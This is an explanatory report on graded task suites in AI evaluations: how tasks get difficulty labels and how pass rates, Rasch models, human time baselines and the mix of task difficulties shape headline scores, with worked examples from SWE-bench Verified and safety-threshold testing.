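# Graded Difficulty and Scoring in AI Capability and Safety Evaluations

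## What a graded task suite is and how it produces a score

A graded task suite is a set of problems, ranging from easy to hard, that evaluators give to an AI model to find out what it can do. The problems may be exam questions or whole jobs, such as breaking into a simulated computer network. Evaluators then reduce the results to one or a few numbers, which appear in product announcements and inform decisions about whether a model is safe to release.

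A *task* is one problem, with its own instructions and its own rule for judging success. The *suite* is the full set of tasks behind a score, and a *tier* is a group of tasks with the same difficulty label, such as apprentice or expert. The *pass rate* is the share of attempts that succeed, on one task or across a tier. The suite's *difficulty mix* is how its tasks are spread from easy to hard. Writers in the field use different terms. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a testing network of nine countries and the European Union, uses "test item" for a single problem and "evaluation" for the set, and adds that others call the set a "benchmark". In this report, a benchmark is a suite in general use, on which many models have scores.

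The method descends from school examinations. Educational testers describe a question by its difficulty and its discrimination, and *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) gives the textbook definitions of both. Difficulty is the proportion of respondents who answer correctly, so a high figure means an easy question. Discrimination is how well the question separates strong respondents from weak ones. Most makers of AI benchmarks borrow only the simplest part of this tradition, compiling questions and averaging the marks. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) calls the likeness between benchmarks and psychological tests superficial, because psychologists put their main effort into checking that a test measures the intended trait and benchmark makers mostly do not.

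### From one attempt to a headline number

The first step is to write the tasks and assign each one a difficulty. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), grades tasks by how much human experience they require. An apprentice-level cyber task requires less than a year of experience, and an expert-level task typically requires more than ten years.

A model then attempts every task, usually several times, because it can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. NAAIMES warns that setting the "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero does not remove this variation, since the way a provider batches its requests can also change the output. UK AISI ran most of its tasks ten times per model.

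Evaluators must score each attempt. UK AISI also publishes Inspect, a software package for running tests, whose manual lists the usual scoring methods. Evaluators can extract the final answer from the model's text and compare it with the right one, measure how close the text is to a reference text, or ask a second model to judge it. They can also apply some other check, such as whether the model produced a valid file.

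A task suite also needs a rule for attempts that break down, and the choice of rule can change the score. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four tasks. The model gets one right and one wrong; on the third the scoring program crashes, and on the fourth the judging model returns a verdict that the software cannot read. Inspect leaves out the last two and reports 1/2. If the third attempt had instead broken down while the model was still working, and the evaluators had chosen to mark the unfinished work as wrong, the score would be 1/3. An empty answer or a detected refusal counts as zero and stays in the denominator, so on a test of dangerous skills, a model that declines to help gets the same mark as a model that cannot.

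Several attempts at a task must now become one score for that task. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists a number of ways to do this, and they can differ wildly. Suppose a model succeeds on 3 attempts out of 10. The mean, which is the default in Inspect, gives 0.3. A majority rule gives 0. "Pass@5" is the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. There are 252 ways to pick five attempts from the ten, and 21 of them contain only failures, so

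$$\text{pass@5} = 1 - \frac{21}{252} \approx 0.92.$$

The chance that five out of five succeed is 0, because the model succeeded only three times. All of these figures describe the same ten attempts. The 0.92 chance of at least one success matters to a burglar who has five tries at a lock, while a bank that wants the model to handle every payment correctly would look at the 0. NAAIMES tells evaluators that the choice of metric affects what they are measuring and asks them to document it.

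Only then do evaluators combine the tasks. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* gives the order that Inspect follows: first across attempts, then across tasks. If $p_i$ is the score on task $i$ and $w_i$ is its *weight*, meaning how much it counts in the total, the suite's score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

With equal weights, this is a plain average. The $p_i$ can come from pass-or-fail results or from *partial credit*, which many suites give for completing some of a task's steps. Evaluators can also average within each tier and then average the tier scores, so that a tier of ten tasks counts as much as a tier of sixty.

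Most readers see the headline number. Inspect shows one figure per test in its listings, which is the first metric of the first score unless the evaluators name another. According to the manual, this default shows the wrong figure when someone has listed the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, before the accuracy.

### Why suites mix difficulties

A suite whose tasks are all equally hard would put most models near 0% or near 100%. The *Rasch model*, a formula from educational testing, makes this easy to see. It treats the chance of success as depending only on the gap between the test-taker's ability, $\theta$, and the task's difficulty, $b$. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, use it in this form:

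$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of solving the task. Three AI models with abilities 3, 4 and 5 would score about 95%, 98% and 99% on a suite where every task has difficulty 0, and with only a hundred tasks, differences that small are hard to distinguish from luck. If every task has difficulty 4, the same models score about 27%, 50% and 73%. At difficulty 9, all three score below 2%.

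Bunching of scores at the top is called a *ceiling effect*, and bunching at the bottom is called a *floor effect*. The suite at difficulty 4 avoids both for these three models, but it would show a floor effect for much weaker models and a ceiling effect for models released in a year or two. If a suite's tasks span a range of difficulties, some of them will be informative for each of these models.

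*SimGuide* (2026) shows a clear ceiling effect. It tested different ways of giving an AI planner information about its user, making the same five comparisons with each of three models. With Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest of the three, all five differences were statistically significant. With GPT-4o, three were. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, only two were, because so many of its plans already earned full marks.

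UK AISI's tiered cyber tasks illustrate a floor effect. No model the institute tested before 2025 could complete any expert-level task, so a suite of only expert tasks would have given all those models a score of zero. It would have hidden a large improvement on apprentice-level tasks, where success rose from under 9% in late 2023 to about 50% for the best models in 2025.

A suite reaches *saturation* when the best models pass nearly every task, so their scores no longer distinguish them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks. But their index measures only how tightly the top scores cluster, so a benchmark can also rate highly when the leading models are stuck at similarly low scores. They call this stagnation, and better models can end it.

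Grading a suite by difficulty delays saturation but does not prevent it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes a recurring pattern across benchmarks in which models solve the easy items, then the hard ones, and then users retire the benchmark or developers game it.

### Models A and B

The running example is an invented suite of 60 easy, 30 medium and 10 hard tasks. Two models each attempt every task.

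| Tier | Number of tasks | Pass rate of model A | Pass rate of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 95% | 85% |
| Medium | 30 | 50% | 50% |
| Hard | 10 | 0% | 40% |

Model A makes fewer mistakes on easy tasks, while Model B has a 40% pass rate on hard tasks that A never solves. The Rasch model cannot settle which is better, because it assumes that the more able test-taker has a better chance on every task. A would have to be more able to fit the easy-tier results, and B would have to be more able to fit the hard-tier results, so no pair of ability values reproduces the table.

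A single cell doesn't show whether a model fails on the same tasks every time. B's 85% on the easy tier could mean that it always solves 51 of the tasks and never the other 9, or that it solves each of the 60 about 85% of the time. A user could work around the first pattern by not giving B certain jobs, but that wouldn't help with the second. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes a real case in which a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. Results varied more from question to question on one set, word problems about small tables, while on the other, about formal logic, the models were less consistent when they were given the same question again.

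### Ranking, tracking and thresholds

People use scores to rank models against each other, to track how fast models are improving, and to decide whether a model has passed a level of capability that calls for safety measures. Both NAAIMES and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* place the choice of purpose at the start of the process, along with the choice of benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) explain why in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapting an idea from psychological testing. They argue that validity is a property of the conclusion drawn from a score, or of the use made of it, and not of the test. A score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, which differ from one conclusion to another.

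The chief assumption in ranking models is that the tasks resemble the work the reader cares about, in difficulty as well as in kind. A firm with mostly routine jobs would pick model A and a laboratory with hard problems would pick model B, but a single total can favour only one of them. Chance also affects rank. NIST separates accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider set of similar questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second. A rank is also only as informative as the set of models compared, and a score that ranks first in spring may be ordinary by autumn. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) calls a population of models a very volatile reference point.

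Tracking progress requires scoring models on the same suite, in the same way, at several dates, with tasks at the difficulty levels where improvement happens. Suppose B is the successor of A and does better on the hard tasks but worse on the easy ones. A chart of total scores could hide both changes because they offset each other. UK AISI avoids this for its cyber tasks by charting each tier separately. It plots the best result so far, which suits a trend, and states that it does not intend the figures as a comparison of specific models. A wide spread of difficulty matters a great deal for tracking because the trend line has to run for years. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) therefore relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which pools many benchmarks of varying difficulty and so stays informative about both weaker and stronger models over a longer span.

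When a suite is used to judge whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, the tasks near that threshold matter most. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) defines an evaluation suite as a collection of tests that helps with a specific risk decision, and recommends testing at the critical difficulty level and within a margin around it. If the hard tier in the example represents the dangerous skill, the 60 easy tasks add almost nothing to the decision, and the medium ones serve at most as an early warning. The relevant scores are A's 0% and B's 40% on the ten hard tasks.

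An overall average can still work as a tripwire. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy under which accuracy above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems, commits the company to a full system of dangerous-capability tests before it develops the model much further or releases it. The model only has to cross this threshold before it becomes dangerous, which is a weaker requirement than measuring the danger itself, but someone still has to show that programming scores rise early enough. NAAIMES mentions worst-case statistics for the risk assessment itself and reserves mean accuracy for questions about typical performance.

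Ceilings and floors ruin a ranking, but they can be harmless or even welcome when scores are compared with a threshold. Freiesleben and Zezulka mention that current methods reach about 99.87% on MNIST, an old benchmark of handwritten digits. The last fraction of a percent is little help in judging which method is better, but the score is good evidence that machines can read digits of that kind. Similarly, if every model scored 0% on the hard tier, the tier would be useless for ranking but could still support a decision to release, provided that ten tasks are enough and that the evaluators elicited each model's best performance. Tasks slightly below the critical level would help show how close the models had come, which the 0% score would not.

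## How a task gets its difficulty

To test a model near a safety threshold, evaluators need to know how hard each task is so that they can pick tasks near that threshold. They can ask experts, time people doing the task, look at which models succeed, or predict difficulty from features of the task, such as the size of its solution. Expert labels and human times measure difficulty for people, while pass rates measure difficulty for models, and the two agree less than one might expect.

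### Expert judgement

An expert can read a task and assign it a level before any model has attempted it. UK AISI sorts its cyber tasks into four levels, from novice to expert, according to the skill and experience a person would need. On this scale, apprentice tasks require less than a year of experience and expert tasks require more than ten years. In its simulated computer networks, where an attack has several stages, the institute also assigns each stage a level based on its complexity.

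Labels based on years of experience are easy to produce and explain, but they describe a person's career and only indirectly the task. A professional may need ten years to pick up knowledge that a language model has already absorbed from text. For example, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on UK AISI's biology questions, so the test is hard by human standards. By 2025 the best models scored up to 1.6 times as high, or about 61%. Yet models of the same period struggled to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish, and one of their mistakes was failing to join the sequences in the right order.

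A single level also hides whether a task is hard because it requires rare knowledge or because there is a lot of it to do. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, therefore record both. Their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, asks AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work through many steps, to build 101 financial spreadsheets from scratch. Each task has a level of difficulty. Easy tasks typically need no deep financial expertise, while Hard ones challenge even seasoned specialists. Each task also has an estimated build time for someone with at least three years of experience, and the longest is 33 hours. (The benchmark's four "importance levels" are a separate matter. They set how much each criterion counts when the finished spreadsheet is graded, and they don't describe the difficulty of the task.)

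One task in the benchmark is rated Medium-Hard, the second-highest level, and has an estimated build time of about nine hours. The agent must forecast a company's accounts for each of 3,653 days, value the company, and answer 130 questions about the results. Poeltl and colleagues say that none of the requirements is hard on its own. Meeting all of them at once is hard, because an expense missing from one day's cash flow makes every later day wrong. Only one of the roughly 20 agents they tested answered all 130 questions correctly.

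The labels roughly predicted the results. The best agent got the numbers right on 59% of tasks rated Medium or harder, but on only 45% of the Hard ones. There are only 20 Hard tasks, though, so 45% is nine successes, and relabeling two or three tasks could change the figure noticeably.

Evaluators can rank two tasks by difficulty more confidently when they build one as a harder version of the other. UK AISI did this with a task about retrieving DNA sequences from an online database. In the easy variant, the model receives the database keys of the sequences. In the hard variant, the model has to work out which sequences it needs and then find them. A person or model that can do the hard variant should also be able to do the easy one. Evaluators therefore know which variant is harder, but not by how much.

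### Timing people

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, grades tasks by how long they take a person. Its suite has about 230 tasks, which range from one second to more than 20 hours. Where it can, METR has one or more people do the task against the clock, and it takes the geometric mean of the successful times:

$$t = (t_1 \times t_2 \times \dots \times t_n)^{1/n}.$$

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people take to complete it. If two people take 2 hours and 8 hours, the length is 4 hours, whereas the ordinary average would be 5. The geometric mean suits these data because people's speeds tend to differ by a factor (one person takes twice as long as another) rather than by a fixed number of minutes. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help.

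In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how noisy these lengths are. It treated each recorded time as the true length multiplied by a random error, with the logarithm of the error following a bell curve. Using tasks that several people had completed, it put the standard deviation of that logarithm at 0.78 for a single timed attempt. To measure the error in researchers' estimates, it looked at tasks that had an estimate first and successful timed attempts later, and found a standard deviation of 1.05. About 80% of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its centre, so the typical errors are factors of

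$$e^{1.28 \times 0.78} \approx 2.7 \quad \text{and} \quad e^{1.28 \times 1.05} \approx 3.8.$$

By METR's rounded figures, 80% of single baselines are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. An estimate for a task that really takes four hours could therefore easily be anywhere from one to sixteen hours.

Adding baselines reduces the standard deviation to $0.78/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ people, so four people would reduce the factor to about 1.65 and narrow the range for the four-hour task to between 2.4 and 6.6 hours. This assumes that their errors are independent. If all four lack the same background knowledge, averaging their times won't correct for it.

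Noise also distorts the top of the scale, because tasks whose recorded lengths are too long by chance are more likely to end up among the longest in the suite. METR concludes that the lengths of most of its longest tasks are probably overestimated, which tends to inflate the time horizons of the strongest models. UK AISI relies on expert estimates to sort its software tasks by length and to track the length of its cyber tasks. If its experts err as much as METR's researchers do, many tasks near a boundary such as one hour will be on the wrong side of it.

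Another problem comes from counting only the people who succeed. METR lists failed attempts among the things its model leaves out, and it doesn't estimate how much they matter. An invented example shows that the effect could be large. Ten people try each of two tasks, with a limit of six hours. On one task, all ten finish in three hours. On the other, two people finish in three hours and the remaining eight are still stuck when time runs out. Under the rule of averaging successful times, both tasks are three hours long. But if we divide all the hours spent by the number of successes, the task that most people failed costs

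$$\frac{8 \times 6 + 2 \times 3}{2} = 27$$

hours per success, against three for the other. Twenty-seven hours may be too high, since some of the eight may have been bored or had the wrong background. Still, three hours is clearly too low as a description of what the task demands of a typical person from this group. The people who finish are likely to be the ablest ones, so a task that few people can do gets its length from the best of them.

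### Using models' results

The simplest way to measure difficulty for models is to count how many of them fail, but the result depends on which models are tested. In the running example, the failure rate on the hard tier is 100% if only model A has attempted it and 60% if only model B has.

The Rasch model deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the models together. Writing $P$ for the chance of success, $\theta$ for ability and $b$ for difficulty, we can rearrange its formula as

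$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - b.$$

This form lets us calculate a task's difficulty from a model's pass rate. If a model of ability 2 passes a task 20% of the time, its log-odds of passing are $\ln(0.2/0.8) \approx -1.39$, so the task's difficulty is $2 + 1.39 = 3.39$. We can then predict, without running it, that a model of ability 0 will pass the task about 3% of the time.

Real abilities show how badly a raw failure rate can mislead. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, gave 2,000 difficult mathematics questions to 35 models and fitted a Rasch model to the answers. Suppose that two evaluators each test three of those models on a question of difficulty 0.6. One picks the three weakest and the other picks three of the strongest. The formula gives these expected results:

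| Models tested | Estimated abilities | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-0.6B | −3.43, −2.80, −2.26 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2, QwQ-32B | 2.41, 2.46, 2.81 | 12% |

Two evaluators who test the same question on different models might call it nearly impossible and easy, respectively. If both know the abilities of their models, they can use the Rasch model to reach roughly the same estimate of the question's difficulty.

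Nobody knows the abilities in advance. The fitting software starts from a grid with one row per model, one column per task, and a pass or fail in each cell, and finds the abilities and difficulties that make this grid most probable. The predictions depend only on the gaps between abilities and difficulties, so adding 5 to all of them would leave the predictions unchanged. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a difficulty of 0.6 in one study can't be compared with a 0.6 in another unless the studies share some tasks or models that tie their scales together.

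The method also can't estimate the difficulty of a task that no model passes from the data alone. A higher difficulty always fits the failures better, so the estimate would be infinite. The software avoids this by starting from an assumption about which difficulties are plausible, and for these tasks that assumption largely determines the answer. This is awkward for safety testing, where people often care most about the tasks that no model can yet do.

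Li and colleagues use two geometry questions to argue that Rasch difficulty is more informative than a failure rate. Each question was solved by 13 of the 35 models (37.14%), but the estimated difficulties were 0.599 for the first and 0.778 for the second. Li and colleagues argue that the first question is easier because four models that they describe as high-ability got it right and the second one wrong.

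This explanation doesn't follow from the Rasch model. The part of the log-likelihood that involves the difficulty of task $j$ is

$$-\,b_j s_j - \sum_i \ln\left(1+e^{\theta_i-b_j}\right),$$

where $s_j$ is the number of models that passed the task. The names of those models do not appear anywhere in it. If the same models attempt two tasks and the same number pass each one, the best-fitting difficulties are equal. The gap must have another source. Li and colleagues had added 400 simulated test-takers to their 35 real ones, and the two questions may have had different totals in the enlarged data. The approximate fitting method could also have produced some of it. In any case, the gap is small: a model of ability 0.6 would have a 50% chance on one question and about 46% on the other.

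A formula that does take account of who passed needs a second number for each task, its discrimination $a$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

When $a$ is large, success depends sharply on ability, so a pass by a weak model is more surprising. Li and colleagues compared this version with the plain Rasch model by hiding 20% of the answers, fitting each formula to the rest, and checking how well it predicted the hidden ones. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. The plain Rasch model scored 91.3%. The version with discrimination scored 86.6%, which rose to 89.8% under different starting assumptions. Data from only 35 real models may be too little to estimate two numbers for every question.

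When every model attempts every task, the Rasch model ranks the tasks in the same order as their failure rates. The Rasch model is most useful when different models have attempted different tasks, as often happens when people combine results from several sources.

### Predicting difficulty from the task itself

Human times and model results both require a person or model to attempt the task. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, tried to predict the difficulty of new tasks without such attempts. They used 45,769 tasks in which an AI agent has to fix a reported software problem, along with the results of several attempts at each task by one agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent solved 49.8% of the tasks on every attempt, 32.5% on none, and 17.7% on some.

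They described each task with 54 measurements. Some concern the known correct fix, such as how many lines it deletes and how many separate places it changes. Others describe the repository (all of the software's files) or the wording of the problem report. They trained a statistical model on 80% of the tasks and tested it on the rest. The model had an AUC of 0.863 when predicting whether the agent would succeed at least once. The exact pass rate was harder to predict, and the measurements explained only 41% of its variation.

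Nearly all of the predictive power came from the fix and the repository. Measurements of the fix alone had an AUC of 0.846, and those of the repository alone had 0.839. The wording of the report alone had an AUC of only 0.599, where 0.5 is chance. Tasks were hardest when the fix deleted many lines or consisted of many small edits far apart. Wording was among the five largest influences on the prediction for 70% of tasks of medium difficulty, but for only 7% of the hardest ones.

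Measurements of the fix are available only after someone has solved the problem, so they can help grade a benchmark but are no help with an open problem. A different fix, with different measurements, might also work. Measurements of the repository avoid these limits, but the number and size of a repository's files could be enough to identify it. The 45,769 tasks come from just 1,553 repositories, about 29 tasks each, and Al-Haque and Johnson split the data by task, so tasks from the same repository could be in both the training and the test portions. The statistical model may therefore have learned which repositories are hard for this agent instead of what makes repositories hard in general. Testing it on repositories that were not in the training data would show whether this happened.

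The results also come from a single agent. Al-Haque and Johnson point out that an agent with a better way of finding the relevant file might have less trouble with large repositories.

Difficulty seems less predictable in mathematics. Li and colleagues tried to judge from the text alone which of two questions on the same topic was harder for models, and their best method was right about 72% of the time. When they tried to predict the difficulty value itself, the typical error was more than one point on the Rasch scale. If a model's actual chance of success is 50%, an error of one point gives a predicted chance of 27% or 73%.

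### How far people and models agree

The choice between human labels and model results would matter little if both put tasks in the same order. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of the two in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They collected results from a public leaderboard for six sets of questions, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models per set, and used the Rasch model to estimate each question's difficulty. To check the estimates, they tested a family of models not used in the fit, and its accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest.

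They then compared these difficulties with measures based on people, including school grade, experts' ratings, the number of reasoning steps, and the length of the question or answer. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the questions in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

Most of the correlations were close to zero. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems, followed by 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in a set of school word problems. But the number of steps had a correlation of −0.08 in the competition problems, and answer length had one of −0.28 in a set of exam questions from many subjects. Neither measure is really a human judgement of difficulty. On school science questions, where Kordi and colleagues had expert ratings, every measure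 had only a weak positive correlation with difficulty for models.

Li and colleagues found something similar with their 2,000 mathematics questions. Each question had a level based on a standard for rating how hard competition problems are for humans, and these levels had a correlation of 0.34 with Rasch difficulty. The correlation with the plain failure rate was almost the same, so the disagreement isn't an artefact of the Rasch model.

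Models can fail a question because of changes in wording that people hardly notice. Li and colleagues rewrote questions without changing the reasoning they required. One puzzle about left- and right-handed table tennis players states in words that there are twice as many right-handers. The rewritten version introduces symbols for the two groups and gives the same fact as an equation. The answer to both is 36, but Qwen2.5-72B solved only the original. Across questions of this kind, accuracy fell by 11 points on easy questions, 13 on medium ones and 19 on hard ones. A human expert would presumably give both versions of a question the same difficulty level.

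The kind of work also affects how hard a task is for a model. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, on the public tasks in its suite. The pass rate on one AI research task rose from 0% to 100%, while both models failed another task every time. METR notes that the newer model is particularly good at optimisation problems, where the aim is to keep improving a result. The time a task takes humans would not have predicted which tasks would suddenly become easy, and METR calls it "a very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for models.

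Despite these low correlations, human labels can probably separate broad tiers of difficulty, but they are probably a poor guide to the order of tasks within a tier or to whether a particular task will be hard for a particular model. On MBABench-2.0, accuracy did fall as the experts' difficulty levels rose. Kordi and colleagues and Li and colleagues each compared questions within one set at a time, where difficulty varies relatively little. School science questions for different grades, for example, are much closer in difficulty to one another than to a financial model that takes nine hours to build. Pooling very easy and very hard tasks would raise the correlation, because the large differences would outweigh the small disagreements. Noise in the labels also lowers the correlation, even when the underlying difficulties match.

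Model-based difficulty has the opposite weakness, in that it predicts what similar models will do but doesn't explain what a pass means. Knowing that a model passes tasks that take a professional a day helps someone decide whether to worry about it, but knowing that it passes tasks of difficulty 2.4 does not. Evaluators who want both can use human labels to describe their tiers and model results to check whether the tasks in each tier belong together.

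### Hard tasks and broken tasks

All of this assumes that the tasks work. A question with a wrong answer in the key looks very hard, because even models that solve it get no credit. The same is true of a programming task whose tests reject correct solutions. The agent that Al-Haque and Johnson studied never solved nearly 15,000 of its tasks (32.5%). Some were surely too difficult for it, but any that were impossible would look the same in the data. A statistical model trained on these results would therefore learn to predict defects along with difficulty.

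Even carefully prepared benchmarks contain faulty problems. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems that developers had vetted by hand. In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of them that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark was faulty, and these were among the problems that looked hardest. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a corrected version of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, which Epoch AI, a research organisation, issued the same year. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

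Trying to make tasks harder can produce more faulty ones. Li and colleagues trained a model to rewrite mathematics questions to make them harder for other models. They rewarded it for both difficulty and correctness, but GPT-5 judged only 42.5% of a sample of the rewritten questions correct. When they trained a smaller version of the model without the correctness reward, the share fell from 45% to 32.5%. They used GPT-5 to filter out faulty questions and had people check the answers before using the rest as a benchmark. Without these checks, other models' scores could have dropped because the questions were faulty, not because they were harder.

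Defects can also make tasks look easier than they are. Al-Haque and Johnson cite two reviews of the original SWE-bench, which found that many apparent successes came from leaked solutions or tests too weak to catch a wrong fix. Success rates fell by more than half once the reviewers removed those cases.

The best evidence that a task works is that someone has solved it independently. After the filtering, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question in one of Li and colleagues' rewritten sets correctly, which would be very unlikely if many answers in the key were wrong. A successful human baseline is the same kind of evidence for METR's tasks. When METR estimates a task's length because everyone who tried it failed, the length is less certain, and there is no successful baseline to show that the task can be done.

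An ambiguous task is harder to classify. On one question in MBABench-2.0's nine-hour spreadsheet task, seven agents reported a balance of 933.6 million when the correct answer was a cash-flow movement of 26.4 million. Poeltl and colleagues count this as misreading the instructions, and the question was clearly answerable, since one agent got it right. But when so many agents make the same error, there is good reason to ask a few human specialists how they would read the question.

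Evaluators can use statistics to help decide which tasks to check first. On a sound task, stronger models should pass more often than weaker ones. Suppose a question has four options and the key is wrong. The five strongest models in a group of ten all choose the correct option and are marked wrong, while the five weakest guess, and one of them happens to match the key. The pass rate is 10%, so the question appears to be hard, and the Rasch model would give it a high difficulty. But the only model that passed is one of the weakest. This pattern is known in educational testing as negative discrimination, and it is a good reason to check the key.

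A flagged task is not always faulty, because strong models may share a weakness. The method also can't detect a broken task that every model fails, since there is no difference between strong and weak models to measure. Someone has to check those tasks by trying to solve them.

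## How the mix of easy and hard tasks shapes an average

A plain average counts every task equally, so each level of difficulty counts in proportion to the number of tasks at that level. For the invented suite of 60 easy, 30 medium and 10 hard tasks, the two models' scores are

$$S_A = 0.6\times 95\% + 0.3\times 50\% + 0.1\times 0\% = 72\%,$$

$$S_B = 0.6\times 85\% + 0.3\times 50\% + 0.1\times 40\% = 70\%.$$

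Model A has the higher average, although only B can solve any hard tasks. B's 40-point lead on hard tasks adds only 4 points to its total, because those tasks are a tenth of the suite, while A's 10-point lead on easy tasks adds 6. If the suite's makers had replaced four easy tasks with hard ones and the pass rates in each tier had stayed the same, the models would have tied at 68.2%, and with five replacements B would have scored higher.

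### Compression and reversal

*Compression* occurs when an average shrinks a real gap between two models because most tasks are easy for both. Suppose B also passed 95% of the easy tasks. It would then match or beat A in every tier and score 76% to A's 72%. The totals would rank the models correctly, but a reader who saw only the totals would think the models were close, even though B can do a kind of work that A can't do at all.

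A *reversal* occurs when the model that is weaker on the tasks of interest gets the higher total, as A does. Except by luck, this happens only if the models' success curves cross, with one model better on easy tasks and the other better on hard ones. If one model does at least as well as the other at every difficulty, its average lead is zero or more under any mix of tasks. Under the Rasch model the curves never cross, so the risk of reversal depends on how far real models' results depart from it.

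For software tasks, the departure seems modest overall. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* fits a Rasch model to the results of 134 systems on 500 tasks and predicts held-out results with an AUC of 0.941. But much of that figure probably comes from easy comparisons, such as a strong system on an easy task against a weak system on a hard one. Two systems with adjacent leaderboard ranks could have crossing curves without lowering the AUC much. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions a possible case in mathematics. By its admittedly rough figures, Gemini 3 Flash solved about 40% of the problems in the lower three tiers of FrontierMath and 20% of those in the top tier, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 60% and 5%.

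The mix of subjects shapes an average in the same way. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) points out that a model that masters a benchmark's largest subject can outscore a more general model. It proposes publishing a model's accuracy together with a measure of how evenly the model performs across subjects.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 vetted software problems, shows both effects with real models. Each problem comes from one of twelve open-source Python projects, and a model passes if its code change satisfies a set of tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 problems from the larger SWE-bench benchmark and estimated how long an engineer would need for each. OpenAI kept as many of the long problems as it could and filled the remaining places at random. Even so, the developers had estimated under 15 minutes for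 196 of the 500 problems and over an hour for only 45.

A model that solved every problem rated under an hour, and none of the others, would therefore score

$$\frac{500-45}{500} = 91\%.$$

In the original SWE-bench, 77.8% of the problems had a rating of under an hour, so the same model would score about 78% there.

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, trace the shortage of long problems to how the benchmark was made. SWE-bench contains only changes that a project accepted and that came with new tests, which favours small, isolated bugs. The screening then removed problems with vague descriptions. Among the remaining problems, the original fix changes an average of 5 lines for those rated under 15 minutes, 14 for those rated 15 minutes to an hour, and 50 for those rated one to four hours. The ratings are rough. Brand and Denain report that when METR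 had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" problems, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

After OpenAI removed broken problems from SWE-bench to make SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% to 33.2%. To check whether the new benchmark was only an easier mix of problems, OpenAI compared scores within each difficulty level. A change in the mix alone would leave those scores the same, which is roughly what OpenAI saw on SWE-bench Lite, an earlier and easier subset. On SWE-bench Verified they went up, so removing broken problems explains at least part of the rise.

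Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives results by difficulty for 88 entries, almost all run with the same simple set of tools. (Its count for the easiest level is 194, two fewer than OpenAI's.) Seven of them show the range:

| Model | Under 15 min (194 tasks) | 15 min–1 h (261) | 1–4 h (42) | Over 4 h (3) | All 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 100% | 97.0% |
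| Inkling Small | 94% | 80% | 43% | 33% | 82.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 77% | 76% | 67% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87% | 75% | 50% | 33% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83% | 67% | 31% | 0% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 48% | 14% | 0% | 54.4% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 46% | 28% | 14% | 0% | 33.6% |

The average compresses the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 does better at every difficulty level, and on problems of one to four hours it passes 76%, compared with 31% for Sonnet 4.5. This 45-point gap contributes less than 4 points to the overall gap of 9.6 because there are only 42 such problems. More than half of the overall gap comes from the middle level.

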